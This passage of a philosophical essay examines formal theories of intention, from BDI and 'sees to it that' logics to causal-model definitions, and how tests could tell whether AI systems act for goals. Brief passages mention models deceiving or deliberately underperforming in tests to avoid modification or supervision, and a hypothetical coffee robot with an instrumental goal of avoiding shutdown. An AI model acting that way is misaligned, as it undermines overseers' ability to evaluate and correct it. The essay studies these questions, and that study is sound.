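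Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately to find out what each model could do. In the tower task, a model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to estimate the height well. They first asked it only to estimate one block's height, then used its errors to simulate how well it would build if it measured that carefully every time. Other tasks required it to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with text from Wikipedia.

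Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task thirty times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and may have fallen only slightly short of using their full abilities. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

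The score also doesn't show whether a model acts *because* of what its actions achieve. Everitt and colleagues point out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a large number of measurements might come from habit rather than care. A closer equivalent of the devaluation test would be to tell a model halfway through that the height of the tower no longer matters, and see whether it stops measuring. For a contingency test, we could tell it that further measurements will repeat the last one.

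The formula is undefined for goals that a model can't influence. If nothing the model could do would make sunshine more likely, its actual result, the random result and the best possible result are all the same, and the score is 0 divided by 0. This seems reasonable for a measure of effort, since it makes no sense to ask how fully someone is using her abilities to bring about something that none of them could affect.

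A further problem with more capable systems is that good behaviour may not reveal the goal behind it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with the wrong goals might still be helpful because being helpful serves those goals. It cites work in which models behaved deceptively or deliberately did badly in tests, arguably to avoid being modified or supervised. A rat in a devaluation test doesn't know it is being tested, but a model that did know might stop pressing the lever only because it expected the experimenter to be looking for that. This is a good reason to study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, although Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the same goal can take different internal forms would still apply.

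## Logics of intention and of bringing something about

In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to turn Bratman's theory of planning into formal logics that describe an agent's state of mind, partly to specify how an artificial agent should behave. Philosophers were meanwhile working on a logic of what people bring about, which describes what an agent's choices guarantee. The efficacy requirement concerns both what a person intends and what she can bring about, which raises the question of whether either kind of logic can express it.

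Both use the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way things might be, past and future included. A person believes something if it is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. If the woman planning a picnic doesn't know whether Saturday will be wet, it is wet in some of these worlds and dry in others, but the sun rises in all of them. We can picture a world as a line, with a single course of events, or as a tree, with one past and a future that branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. If worlds are trees, someone can be certain which world she is in and still have a choice.

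### Goals as chosen worlds

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analyse intention as a goal to which the agent is committed. Each possible world in their theory is a single timeline. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, restate the theory in a slightly simpler form. The agent selects the worlds she prefers from those her beliefs leave open, and her goals are whatever is true in all the selected worlds. A woman who is certain it will rain on Saturday can't have a dry Saturday as a goal, though she may still want one.

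This rule has an awkward consequence. If the sun rises tomorrow in every world she thinks possible, then it rises in every world she selects, so the sunrise is one of her goals. The same goes for anything else she is sure of. Cohen and Levesque deal with this by defining narrower kinds of goal. In the simplified version, where Bel(p) means that she believes p, and Pref(p) means that p is true in all the worlds she has selected:

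- *Achievement goal.* She believes that p is false now, and in all her selected worlds it is true at some time: AGoal(p) = Pref(eventually p) and Bel(not p).
- *Persistent goal.* She has this achievement goal and will keep it until she believes either that p has come about or that it never will: PGoal(p) = AGoal(p), and AGoal(p) until [Bel(p) or Bel(never p)].
- *Intention.* She has this persistent goal and believes that at some time she will perform an action after which p is true: Intend(p) = PGoal(p) and Bel(eventually she does some act α, and p is true after α).

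The definition of an achievement goal excludes whatever the agent believes is already true, such as that the earth is round, but it doesn't exclude a future sunrise. At midnight, a woman believes the sun isn't up and is certain it will rise, so the sunrise is one of her achievement goals. If she stays certain until she sees it, the sunrise is also a persistent goal.

Only the clause about action could stop her from intending the sunrise, but it requires only that the sun be up after her action, not that the action cause the sunrise. Suppose she knows that she will put the kettle on just before dawn. She then believes that she will perform an action after which the sun is up, so she counts as intending the sunrise. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) reproduces Cohen and Levesque's original definition, which also requires her to be committed to having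 believed, just before acting, that some act of hers would end with the sun up. This doesn't rule out intending the sunrise, because she can foresee having that belief too, and whatever she foresees with certainty is true in all the worlds she selects.

In another respect, the simplified definition is too strict. Because each world has only one future, the definition requires the agent to believe that she *will* perform an action after which p is true. Davidson's carbon copier doubts that the tenth sheet is legible, so by this definition he doesn't intend to make ten copies. Cognitivists also hold that he doesn't.

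Under the persistence clause, whether someone intends something today depends on what she does later. If she decides on Wednesday to hold a picnic and drops the idea on Thursday because she gets a better invitation, she never had a persistent goal, and so never intended the picnic. Cohen and Levesque also describe a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop when certain other conditions hold. In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin instead look for conditions under which achievement goals persist.

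Munindar Singh found a stranger consequence. Suppose a woman has a persistent goal that her lost ring should turn up. With two of the theory's assumptions, that nobody keeps such a goal for ever and that her beliefs about whether the ring has turned up are always true, the argument runs:

1. She will drop the goal at some time.
2. She will drop it only when she believes that the ring has turned up or that it never will.
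3. She never comes to believe that it never will.
4. So at some time she believes that it has turned up.
5. So it turns up.

Nothing in the argument requires her to look for the ring. Her commitment and good judgement are enough to guarantee its return, however unlikely that is. Creel and colleagues reply by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting for ever. She must then at some time believe that what she is about to do will achieve her goal, unless she comes to think the goal is out of reach. The argument now involves action again, although "achieve" still means only that the result follows.

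Singh also noticed that, under the original definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend to chop is to have a persistent goal of having just chopped, and a lumberjack who has just chopped believes he has already achieved that goal. Creel and colleagues answer that he intends each chop for its outcome, and the second chop is meant to deepen the cut. They conclude that people should intend actions only for the sake of some result. This answer works less well for someone who hums the same note twice because he enjoys humming it.

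### Intentions as branches

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman in treating intention as a state separate from belief and desire and not definable in terms of them. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.) They model each possible world as a tree. They use several trees to represent what the agent doesn't know, and the branches within each tree to represent what she could do and whether her attempts would succeed.

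In this logic, every tree the agent thinks possible must contain a goal tree, formed by cutting away some of its branches. Every goal tree must in turn contain an intention tree, whose branches are the courses of action she has committed to. She intends whatever is true in all her intention trees. Since cutting can't add a branch, she can intend something only if every tree she thinks possible has at least one branch on which it happens. She need not believe that events will follow that branch, because whether her attempts succeed depends on the environment. A basketball player shooting from the halfway line can therefore intend to score even though he expects to miss.

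This requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose a woman wants to go to the beach but isn't sure whether the only bridge is open. In one of the worlds she thinks possible, the bridge is closed and no branch leads to the beach, so under this requirement she can't intend to go there. By Davidson's weaker standard she could, which seems right, because people often set out without being sure that the way is clear. Rao and Georgeff mention that other links between beliefs and goals are possible.

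Rao and Georgeff particularly wanted to avoid the problem of inevitable facts. They require every belief tree to contain a goal tree, but they don't require every goal tree to come from a belief tree, and they treat intention trees in the same way. A woman who is certain that the sun will rise can therefore have an extra intention tree in which it doesn't. The sunrise then isn't true in all her intention trees, so she doesn't intend it. The same approach works for a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's theory lets her avoid intending the pain only if at some time she stops believing that the filling will cause it. On Rao and Georgeff's theory, one of her intention trees can contain a painless filling. Including a scenario that she is sure can't happen is odd, but it doesn't change her beliefs, so she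 can still decide to take a painkiller with her.

However, the extra trees are optional. Rao and Georgeff show that an agent need not intend what she thinks inevitable, but their axioms don't prevent her from intending it. The picnicker can't intend sunshine if she doesn't know whether Saturday will be sunny, because some of the worlds she thinks possible have no sunny branch, but she can intend it if she becomes certain that it will be sunny whatever she does. The efficacy requirement should imply the reverse. Rao and Georgeff also admit that in their logic everyone intends every logical truth, such as that on Saturday it will either rain or not rain.

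The logic connects intention to conduct through a single axiom: if an agent intends to perform a basic action now, she attempts it. The logic also allows intentions about anything else, including other people's acts, but the agent acts only on intentions to do something.

Persistence isn't part of what an intention is on this view. Rao and Georgeff treat it as a policy, and agents can have different policies:

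- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops it if she stops believing that it is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent also drops it if it is no longer one of her goals.

The woman who changed her mind on Thursday did intend on Wednesday to have the picnic, and her commitment was simply open-minded. But a version of Singh's problem remains. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has achieved what she intends, given their further axiom that nobody keeps an intention forever. They point out that the proof doesn't use the axiom that intentions lead to action. They then prove a more useful result about agents who do only what they intend and keep the relevant beliefs throughout.

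### Seeing to it that

None of these logics includes the idea of making something happen. Philosophers have tried to isolate it with the phrase "sees to it that", which logicians shorten to "stit". In about 1100, Anselm of Canterbury already analysed doing as making something so, or not so. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) sets out a modern version that he developed with Perloff.

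It uses a tree of moments. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and at each moment an agent's choices divide the histories that pass through it into groups. By choosing, she rules out every group but one, but she doesn't decide which history in that group will be the actual one. Suppose the woman at the picnic can put up an awning or leave it down, and it may or may not rain. Four histories pass through the moment of her choice:

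| History | Her choice | The weather stays dry | The bread stays dry | 2 + 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Awning up | No | Yes | Yes |
| h₂ | Awning up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h₃ | Awning down | No | No | Yes |
| h₄ | Awning down | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the *deliberative* version of the operator, which Belnap credits to Franz von Kutschera and John Horty, she sees to it that p if two conditions hold:

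- *The positive condition.* p is true on every history in the group she chooses.
- *The negative condition.* p is false on at least one history through that moment.

If she puts up the awning, the bread stays dry on both h₁ and h₂. If she leaves it down, the bread gets wet on h₃. So by putting up the awning, she sees to it that the bread stays dry. She never sees to it that the weather stays dry, because rain is possible whatever she chooses. On h₄ she leaves the awning down and the bread stays dry, as she wanted, but she hasn't seen to it. The operator therefore distinguishes bringing about what one wants from getting it by luck.

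Without the negative condition, she would see to it that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever she did, since this is true on every history in either group. Brian Chellas's 1969 operator has this consequence because it defines a person as seeing to whatever holds in all the worlds that are under her control or respond to her action. The negative condition also prevents some bad inferences. A nurse who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged doesn't thereby see to it that there is an injured man, even though the first implies the second, because he was already injured before she chose.

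The negative condition doesn't require that the bread *would* have got wet without the awning, and on h₄ it stays dry. Ingmar Pörn, who worked on an earlier logic of agency, considered the stronger requirement that the result would not have come about without the agent's action, but rejected it and required only that the result not be independent of what she did.

*The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty 1995) applies the deliberative operator to omission, ability and obligation. Under the operator that Belnap and Perloff introduced in 1988, an agent sees to a result only if an earlier choice of hers guaranteed it. Belnap considers someone who runs a mile in exactly ten minutes. She could have dropped out at any point, so no single choice guaranteed her time. He therefore allows a whole chain of choices, continuing up to the finish, to count as what guaranteed it. This is close to the guidance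 that seemed to be missing when the climber's hands slipped. The example also shows how deciding to do something differs from seeing to it. At the start, the runner can decide to run a ten-minute mile, but nothing she chooses then ensures that she will.

### Outcomes that would have come about anyway

On the deliberative operator, whoever sees to something could have refrained, because the negative condition guarantees that the result fails on some history, so the agent had a choice that left this history open and didn't ensure the result. Harry Frankfurt published a well-known kind of case in 1969 that puts in doubt whether an agent must have been able to refrain. A man does something for his own reasons, while someone else stands ready to make sure that it happens if he doesn't do it, but never has to step in.

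Suppose a farmhand shuts a gate at dusk, and his employer would have shut it a minute later if the farmhand hadn't. It is settled that the gate will be shut by nightfall, so the farmhand doesn't see to it that the gate is shut by then, even though he shut it. A defender of the "sees to it that" operator can reply that the farmhand saw to it that *he* shut the gate, which wasn't settled.

This reply is less convincing if the employer would have intervened in the farmhand's brain and made *him* shut the gate. The defender can offer a finer description, that the farmhand saw to it that he shut the gate without interference. But that assumes he had a choice that would have led to the interference. If the employer was watching for an involuntary twitch that comes before any choice, the farmhand had only one option. No result of his could then meet the negative condition, so he saw to nothing.

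Someone who believes that responsibility requires alternatives can accept this, but it is harder to accept about intention. The farmhand intended to shut the gate, and it shut because of his intention and in the way he meant. On Ferrero's account that is executive success, whether or not anyone was waiting to step in. The negative condition is therefore too strong a test of whether someone has carried out an intention, though it may be a good test of whether the outcome was up to them.

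If determinism is true, a single history passes through each moment, every truth about the future is settled, and nobody ever sees to anything. Belnap treats the branches as real possibilities, not as representations of what people don't know, so in this respect the operator fits the power reading of the efficacy requirement. Rao and Georgeff's trees represent what the agent believes to be open, so they fit the belief reading. A determinist might use them to describe her own deliberation, much as Kapitan suggests.

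The operator works better when two people each do enough to produce a result. Suppose two boys choose at the same moment whether to throw a stone at a bottle, either stone would break it, and both boys throw. Each boy's choice ensures that the bottle breaks, whatever the other does, and the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown. Each therefore sees to it that the bottle breaks. Pörn's stronger requirement would imply that neither did, because if either boy had not thrown, the other's stone would still have broken the bottle.

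Suppose the second boy's stone arrives late and flies through the air where the bottle used to be. His choice still ensured that the bottle would break, so he too sees to it that the bottle breaks, although his stone never touched it. The operator depends only on which results each choice leaves open, not on how a result came about, so it can't be used to distinguish causing something from making it certain.

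### Intending to see to it

Belnap claims that words such as "intend", "plan" and "promise" must be followed by a description of the agent's own agency. If we can't use "sees to it that" to paraphrase what someone intends, we have misdescribed her intention. This is a generous version of the own action condition, since it allows a father to intend to see to it that his son wears a coat.

The claim suggests a way to combine the two kinds of logic, which Meyer and colleagues also discuss. To intend p would be to intend to see to it that p, and the agent would have to believe, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, that there is a branch on which she does so. The picnicker could no longer intend sunshine, even if she were certain of it, because she doesn't believe she sees to it on any branch. She also couldn't intend the sunrise by planning to put the kettle on. This comes much closer to the efficacy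 requirement than either logic does alone.

The account may now be too strict, because seeing to something requires a guarantee. The woman can't intend that her sister come to the picnic if the sister is choosing at the same moment. Belnap assumes that when several agents choose at once, every combination of their choices is possible. So whatever the woman chooses, her sister stays at home on some history, unless the sister has no alternative to coming, in which case her coming is already settled. Two people lifting a heavy sofa face the same difficulty that Velleman raised, since neither one's choice ensures that the sofa goes up. The awning example also fails the test if the awning leaks on even one history in a million.

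A natural remedy would be to require only that the agent's choice make the result more likely, but this would mean adding probabilities to these logics, which classify histories only as possible or impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out to combine their logic with the quantitative methods of decision theory. Probabilities would allow for leaky awnings and poor marksmen, but we would also need to represent causes to determine which boy broke the bottle.

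People's reasons are also missing. Suppose one woman puts up an awning to keep the bread dry, and another does the same to spoil her neighbours' view. Each sees to it that the bread stays dry and that the view is spoiled. Belnap acknowledges that his approach leaves out any "intentional relation" between the agent and the result. Rao and Georgeff can give the two women different intention trees, one with dry bread on every branch and the other with a spoiled view, but they have to know what each woman intends before drawing the trees.

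## Intention in causal models of decision-making

One woman might put up an awning to keep her bread dry, and another to spoil her neighbours' view. We can tell their intentions apart by asking what each would do if the bread were certain to stay dry anyway. The first would leave the awning down, but the second would still put it up.

Several AI researchers have based definitions of intention on this idea. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls intention a contested term in the field and notes that other modern work keeps Cohen and Levesque's idea of a persistent goal and mainly makes it easier to use. The approach based on guaranteed results starts instead from a causal model that includes what the agent values.

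### A graph of the picnic

A causal influence model has three kinds of variable. Decision variables stand for what the agent does, utility variables for how good the result is for her, and chance variables for everything else. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and a function for each variable gives the details. For the woman who cares about her bread, the graph might look like this:

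```
 Weather ───────────┐
    │               │
    ▼               ▼
  Bread ───────► Enjoyment
    ▲               ▲
    │               │
 Awning ────────────┘
    │
    ▼
 Neighbours' view
```

In this causal model, the woman's decision is whether to put up the awning, and her enjoyment is the utility. The bread gets wet only if it rains and the awning is down. The arrow from the awning to her enjoyment represents the effort of putting the awning up. For the spiteful woman, we would add an arrow from the neighbours' view to her enjoyment.

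*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of question about causal models. We can ask what we can infer from an event, what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, and what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Definitions of intention need the third kind because they compare two choices under the same circumstances.

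### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They first define intending to *affect* a variable. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if some other action would be at least as good as the one she chose, provided the variable still took the value that her chosen action would give it.

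Suppose the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Dry bread is worth 10 to the woman, sunshine is worth 20, and putting up the awning subtracts 1 from her total.

- Awning up: 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 19.
- Awning down: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.
- Awning down, with the bread as dry as the awning would have kept it: 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

If the bread is already safe, she does better to leave the awning down, so she intends to affect the bread. If we instead hold the weather fixed at whatever it would be with the awning up, leaving the awning down is still worth 15, because the awning doesn't affect the weather. She therefore doesn't intend to affect the weather, although she values sunshine twice as much as dry bread.

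Sometimes a person acts for several reasons, and no single variable is enough to explain the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. Working lowers the value by 1, so the job is worth 7. Not working would be worth only 5 if he got the money anyway and only 3 if he impressed his girlfriend anyway, but it would be worth 8 if he got both. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of variables that would make another action at least as good if their outcomes were secured anyway, and the man intends to affect everything in that set.

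An agent intends to *bring about* a particular result if three conditions hold:

1. She intends to affect the variable in question.
2. She thinks that her action might lead to that result.
3. No other result that she thinks it might lead to has a higher expected utility.

The third condition handles cases like a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, knowing that the operation may kill him. She intends to affect whether he lives, but if he dies, she didn't intend his death, because his recovery was the better of the two possible results.

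The definition also implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be the more natural word, both here and for a doctor whose operation has a 30 per cent chance of complete remission. Cognitivists would also prefer "hopes", since the buyer doesn't believe she will win. But the definition is closer to Sinhababu's view, on which a small chance is enough for intention.

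Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a worse problem with the third condition. In their example, a program that recommends videos gets utility when the user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. To add numbers to their example, suppose a user who stays awake watches for at most an hour, while a sleeping user leaves the app on for eight. The program can affect how long a waking user watches, so it intends to affect viewing time, and eight hours is the best possible viewing time. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program therefore intends the eight hours, although nothing it shows sends anyone to sleep, and doesn't intend the one hour it actually brings about.

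Their first condition alone excludes the weather, which is a separate variable that the woman can't affect. But it doesn't exclude a lucky value of a variable that the agent can affect on other occasions.

### Guaranteeing an outcome where it matters

Ward and colleagues solve this by asking about an outcome in particular circumstances. A *setting* fixes everything that the model leaves to chance, such as whether the user is asleep. On their definition, an agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if:

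1. There is a set of variables Y that includes the one in question, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings w. The given setting is in the set w for the variable in question.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ would be at least as good as π if the variables in Y had, in the settings w, the values that π would give them.
3. No smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

In symbols, the second condition is

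E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π̂, with Y = Y_π in w)

where E(U | π) is the expected utility of following π, and Y_π is the value that Y has under π.

Suppose the user is asleep with probability 0.2, wants comedy with probability 0.4 and wants drama with probability 0.4. If she is awake, she watches anything addictive, but watches other content only if it is what she wants. The program's utility is 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't, and a sleeping user counts as watching. The program always shows addictive content, and we compare this with always showing comedy.

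| Setting | Probability | Addictive content | Comedy | Comedy, with watching guaranteed when she wants drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected utility** | | **1** | **0.6** | **1** |

Comedy scores 0.4 less than addictive content, and guaranteeing that the user watches when she wants drama makes up exactly that difference. Guaranteeing it when she wants comedy adds nothing, since she would watch the comedy anyway. So the program intentionally causes her to watch when she wants drama if we compare it with always showing comedy, and when she wants comedy if we compare it with always showing drama.

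The program does not intend that she "watch" while asleep under any comparison. The app stays on while she sleeps whatever the program shows, so guaranteeing that it stays on can't improve any alternative. If a set of settings that includes sleep is enough to make an alternative as good, the same set without sleep is also enough, so the third condition rules out the larger set.

Dividing the outcome by settings also helps with agents who pursue different results in different circumstances. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. He intentionally sends them east when the mines are in the east and west when the mines are in the west. If his signal doesn't get through and a submarine heads for the mines by chance, he wanted that result but didn't intentionally cause it.

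In the logic of "seeing to it that", a woman who puts up the awning sees to it that the bread stays dry even if it never rains. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, she intentionally causes the bread to stay dry only if it rains, because without rain it would have stayed dry anyway.

### Causes, paths and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that whatever an agent intentionally causes, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof runs roughly as follows:

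1. Suppose the agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting.
2. Suppose also that the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in that setting.
3. Then guaranteeing the outcome there does nothing to improve the alternative, and we could leave that setting out.
4. But the definition doesn't allow any setting that we could leave out.
5. So the alternative would not have led to that outcome, and the agent's decision made the difference.

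This is a version of the efficacy requirement. It matches the belief reading because it concerns the agent's own model. If we drew the graph from the facts instead, the requirement would match the power reading.

The theorem doesn't require the decision to guarantee the outcome. A woman who invites her sister to a picnic can intentionally cause her to come in settings where the sister comes only because of the invitation, even if the sister stays at home in other settings. A one-in-a-million chance that an awning will leak doesn't rule out intention either. But a woman who puts the kettle on before dawn doesn't intend the sun to rise, even if she is certain that it will.

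Two further results show that the graph alone tells us which outcomes an agent could intend, though not which ones it does. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the picnic graph, the bread is on such a path. No arrow leads from the awning to the weather, and none leads from the neighbours' view to the woman's enjoyment, so she can't intend anything about the weather or the view. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, we can choose the functions and probabilities so that the agent does intend the outcome.

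These paths matter for AI safety because they include means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before the coffee is ready. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any that were certain to happen anyway. Researchers call goals that serve only as means *instrumental goals*, and they worry about ones like avoiding being switched off.

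Tom Everitt and others had earlier defined an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one over a variable if it could change its expected utility by choosing how its decision affects that variable separately from the decision's other effects. Like intentions, these incentives can arise only where a causal path runs from the decision through the variable to utility. But an incentive concerns what an ideal policy would gain or lose, whereas an intention concerns why the agent follows the policy it has. A badly trained coffee robot, for example, might have an incentive to avoid being switched off but never act on it.

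For Broome, a person can intend an end without intending the necessary means, though this is irrational. The coffee robot can't be incoherent in this way, because we infer its intentions from a policy that already includes the means. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts and set aside intentions for the future, so it is hard to represent someone who has decided on a picnic but hasn't yet done anything about it. They argue that choosing a policy commits an agent to its later acts. This isn't the commitment Bratman had in mind, because a person can be disposed to act in a certain way without having settled whether to do so.

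### Inferring an intention from behaviour

We usually can't look up what an artificial system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition. It builds on Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome, and no smaller guarantee would have produced a change. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the system always adapts in the best possible way and changes its policy only to gain utility.

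The method resembles the contingency test, in which a rat gets its pellets whether or not it presses the lever. Ward and colleagues applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. A program trained on that version kept running to the right even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it wasn't running to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the far right when the coin was directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, the second program intended to get the coin.

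Strictly, the definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say can't be done in practice. For the first program, they conclude only that getting the coin wasn't enough reason by itself to run right.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

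In another demonstration, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and kept hinting if the user suggested an apple for breakfast, but stopped if the user had already suggested a banana. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it.

A third example was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, so teaching him wasn't intentional. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to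 avoiding harm. In that case, teaching him may have been intentional. A further trial could have the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, then the user's claim to know how wasn't what changed its answer.

These 2024 demonstrations used single prompts and a model that is now old. Ward and colleagues say that the method works only if the observer's causal model matches the system's own, and that it is unclear to what extent a language model uses a causal model in a robustly optimal way. They also found it hard to decide when a reply had changed enough to count, and settled on requiring a change in meaning.

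A more basic difficulty is that the definition requires a change of *policy*, whereas the demonstrations show only a change of reply. When somebody lights a fire and the room warms up, a thermostat switches the heating off, but its policy of heating the room when it is cold stays the same. GPT-4 might likewise be following the same policy when it gives a different answer to a longer message. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the term "policy" applies to language models, but without the distinction between a change of policy and a change of act, almost any device that responds to its surroundings would have intentions.

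Even a real change of policy may not be enough to show intention if intending requires a particular state of mind. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that attributing intentions to animals helps us predict what they do without establishing that they have any. But the guarantee test requires more than successful prediction. If a system stops working towards a result once the result is secure, that is some evidence that it was aiming at the result, though not that it intended it.

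### Side effects that the agent foresees

On either definition, nobody intends a mere side effect. This agrees with Bratman's view that a marathon runner doesn't intend to wear down his shoes, but it creates a problem for the law. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, takes an example from the Law Commission for England and Wales. The owner of an aeroplane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He knows that the explosion will kill the passengers, but he doesn't want them dead.

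Suppose the bomb is certain to work. In Ashton's version, the insurance money is worth 100 to the owner, the deaths are worth some negative amount *k*, and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 + *k*. If the insurers would pay anyway, going shopping would be worth 101 and he would do that instead, so he intends to get the money. If the passengers would die anyway, going shopping would be worth only 1 + *k* and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend their deaths.

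Courts don't excuse him for that reason. English law recognises *oblique intent*, which covers the side effects of what a person directly intends. A jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious harm was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew it. The American Model Penal Code treats such a person as acting "knowingly", which it distinguishes from acting with the purpose of killing.

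Ashton adds oblique intent to the formal definitions. An agent that directly intends one result also obliquely intends another if either of these probabilities is above some high threshold:

- the probability of the other result, given the agent's action;
- the probability of the other result, given that the action achieves what the agent directly intends.

The second probability covers cases like a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner gets what he wants, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

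Neither probability depends on what the agent values, which makes oblique intent easier to establish than direct intent. But neither depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The sun is virtually certain to rise the day after the owner plants the bomb, so the sunrise would also count as obliquely intended, unless "side effect" already implies that the action caused it. Oblique intent needs its own version of the efficacy requirement, and it would be enough to add that the result was less likely under some alternative action.

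Which effects count as side effects also depends on how finely the model describes them. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop of track that leads back to them, but the trolley will hit a man on the loop and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, then on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, the bystander intends his death. They think the second model suits a bystander who can't imagine one without the other.

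### Which alternatives to compare

Both definitions compare what the agent does with a *reference set* of alternatives, which someone has to choose. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies this as an important difference from an earlier definition by Kleiman-Weiner and others, which used every available action.

A man's intention in taking a new job can depend on which alternative we compare the job with. Compared with not working, he took the job both for the money and to impress his girlfriend. But suppose his family expected him to take a different job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. Compared with that job, the money is no reason for his choice, and he intended only to impress his girlfriend.

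Including every alternative in the reference set can also give the wrong result. Suppose a philanthropist can support five schools and four clinics, support two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1, so the first programme is worth 8 and the second 6. If five schools were certain to get support anyway, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would prefer it to the first. If four clinics were certain to get support instead, the first programme would still be best. This method therefore implies that he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares about both equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing.

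But doing nothing can be the wrong comparison too. In another of their examples, a man saves George when he could have saved both Tom and Jim, because saving them would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended just to save George. His intention to protect his shoes appears only if we also compare his choice with what he *ought* to have done.

In the recommender example, the program could also have shown each user what she wanted. This would have kept every user watching, so its expected utility is 1 without any guarantee. If this is the only alternative in the reference set, the program doesn't intend anything by showing addictive content. That may be right if the question is why it showed addictive content *rather than* what users wanted, since it had no reason to prefer either, but it is wrong if the question is why it showed addictive content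 at all. This isn't a fatal objection, because people's reasons for acting also often depend on which alternative the action is compared with. But anyone making a claim about a system's intentions should state which alternatives they assume.

The choice of variables can also lead to the wrong result. A student values good grades at 10, the job they lead to at another 10, and studying at −1. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she wouldn't need to study. The smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make studying unnecessary therefore contains only the grades, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. They correct this by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires a smallest set and needs the same correction.

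### Intention in language models

Researchers publishing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether language models have intentions. Much of their work concerns *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. Beliefs and desires have intentionality, as intentions do, so a system could have it without intending anything.

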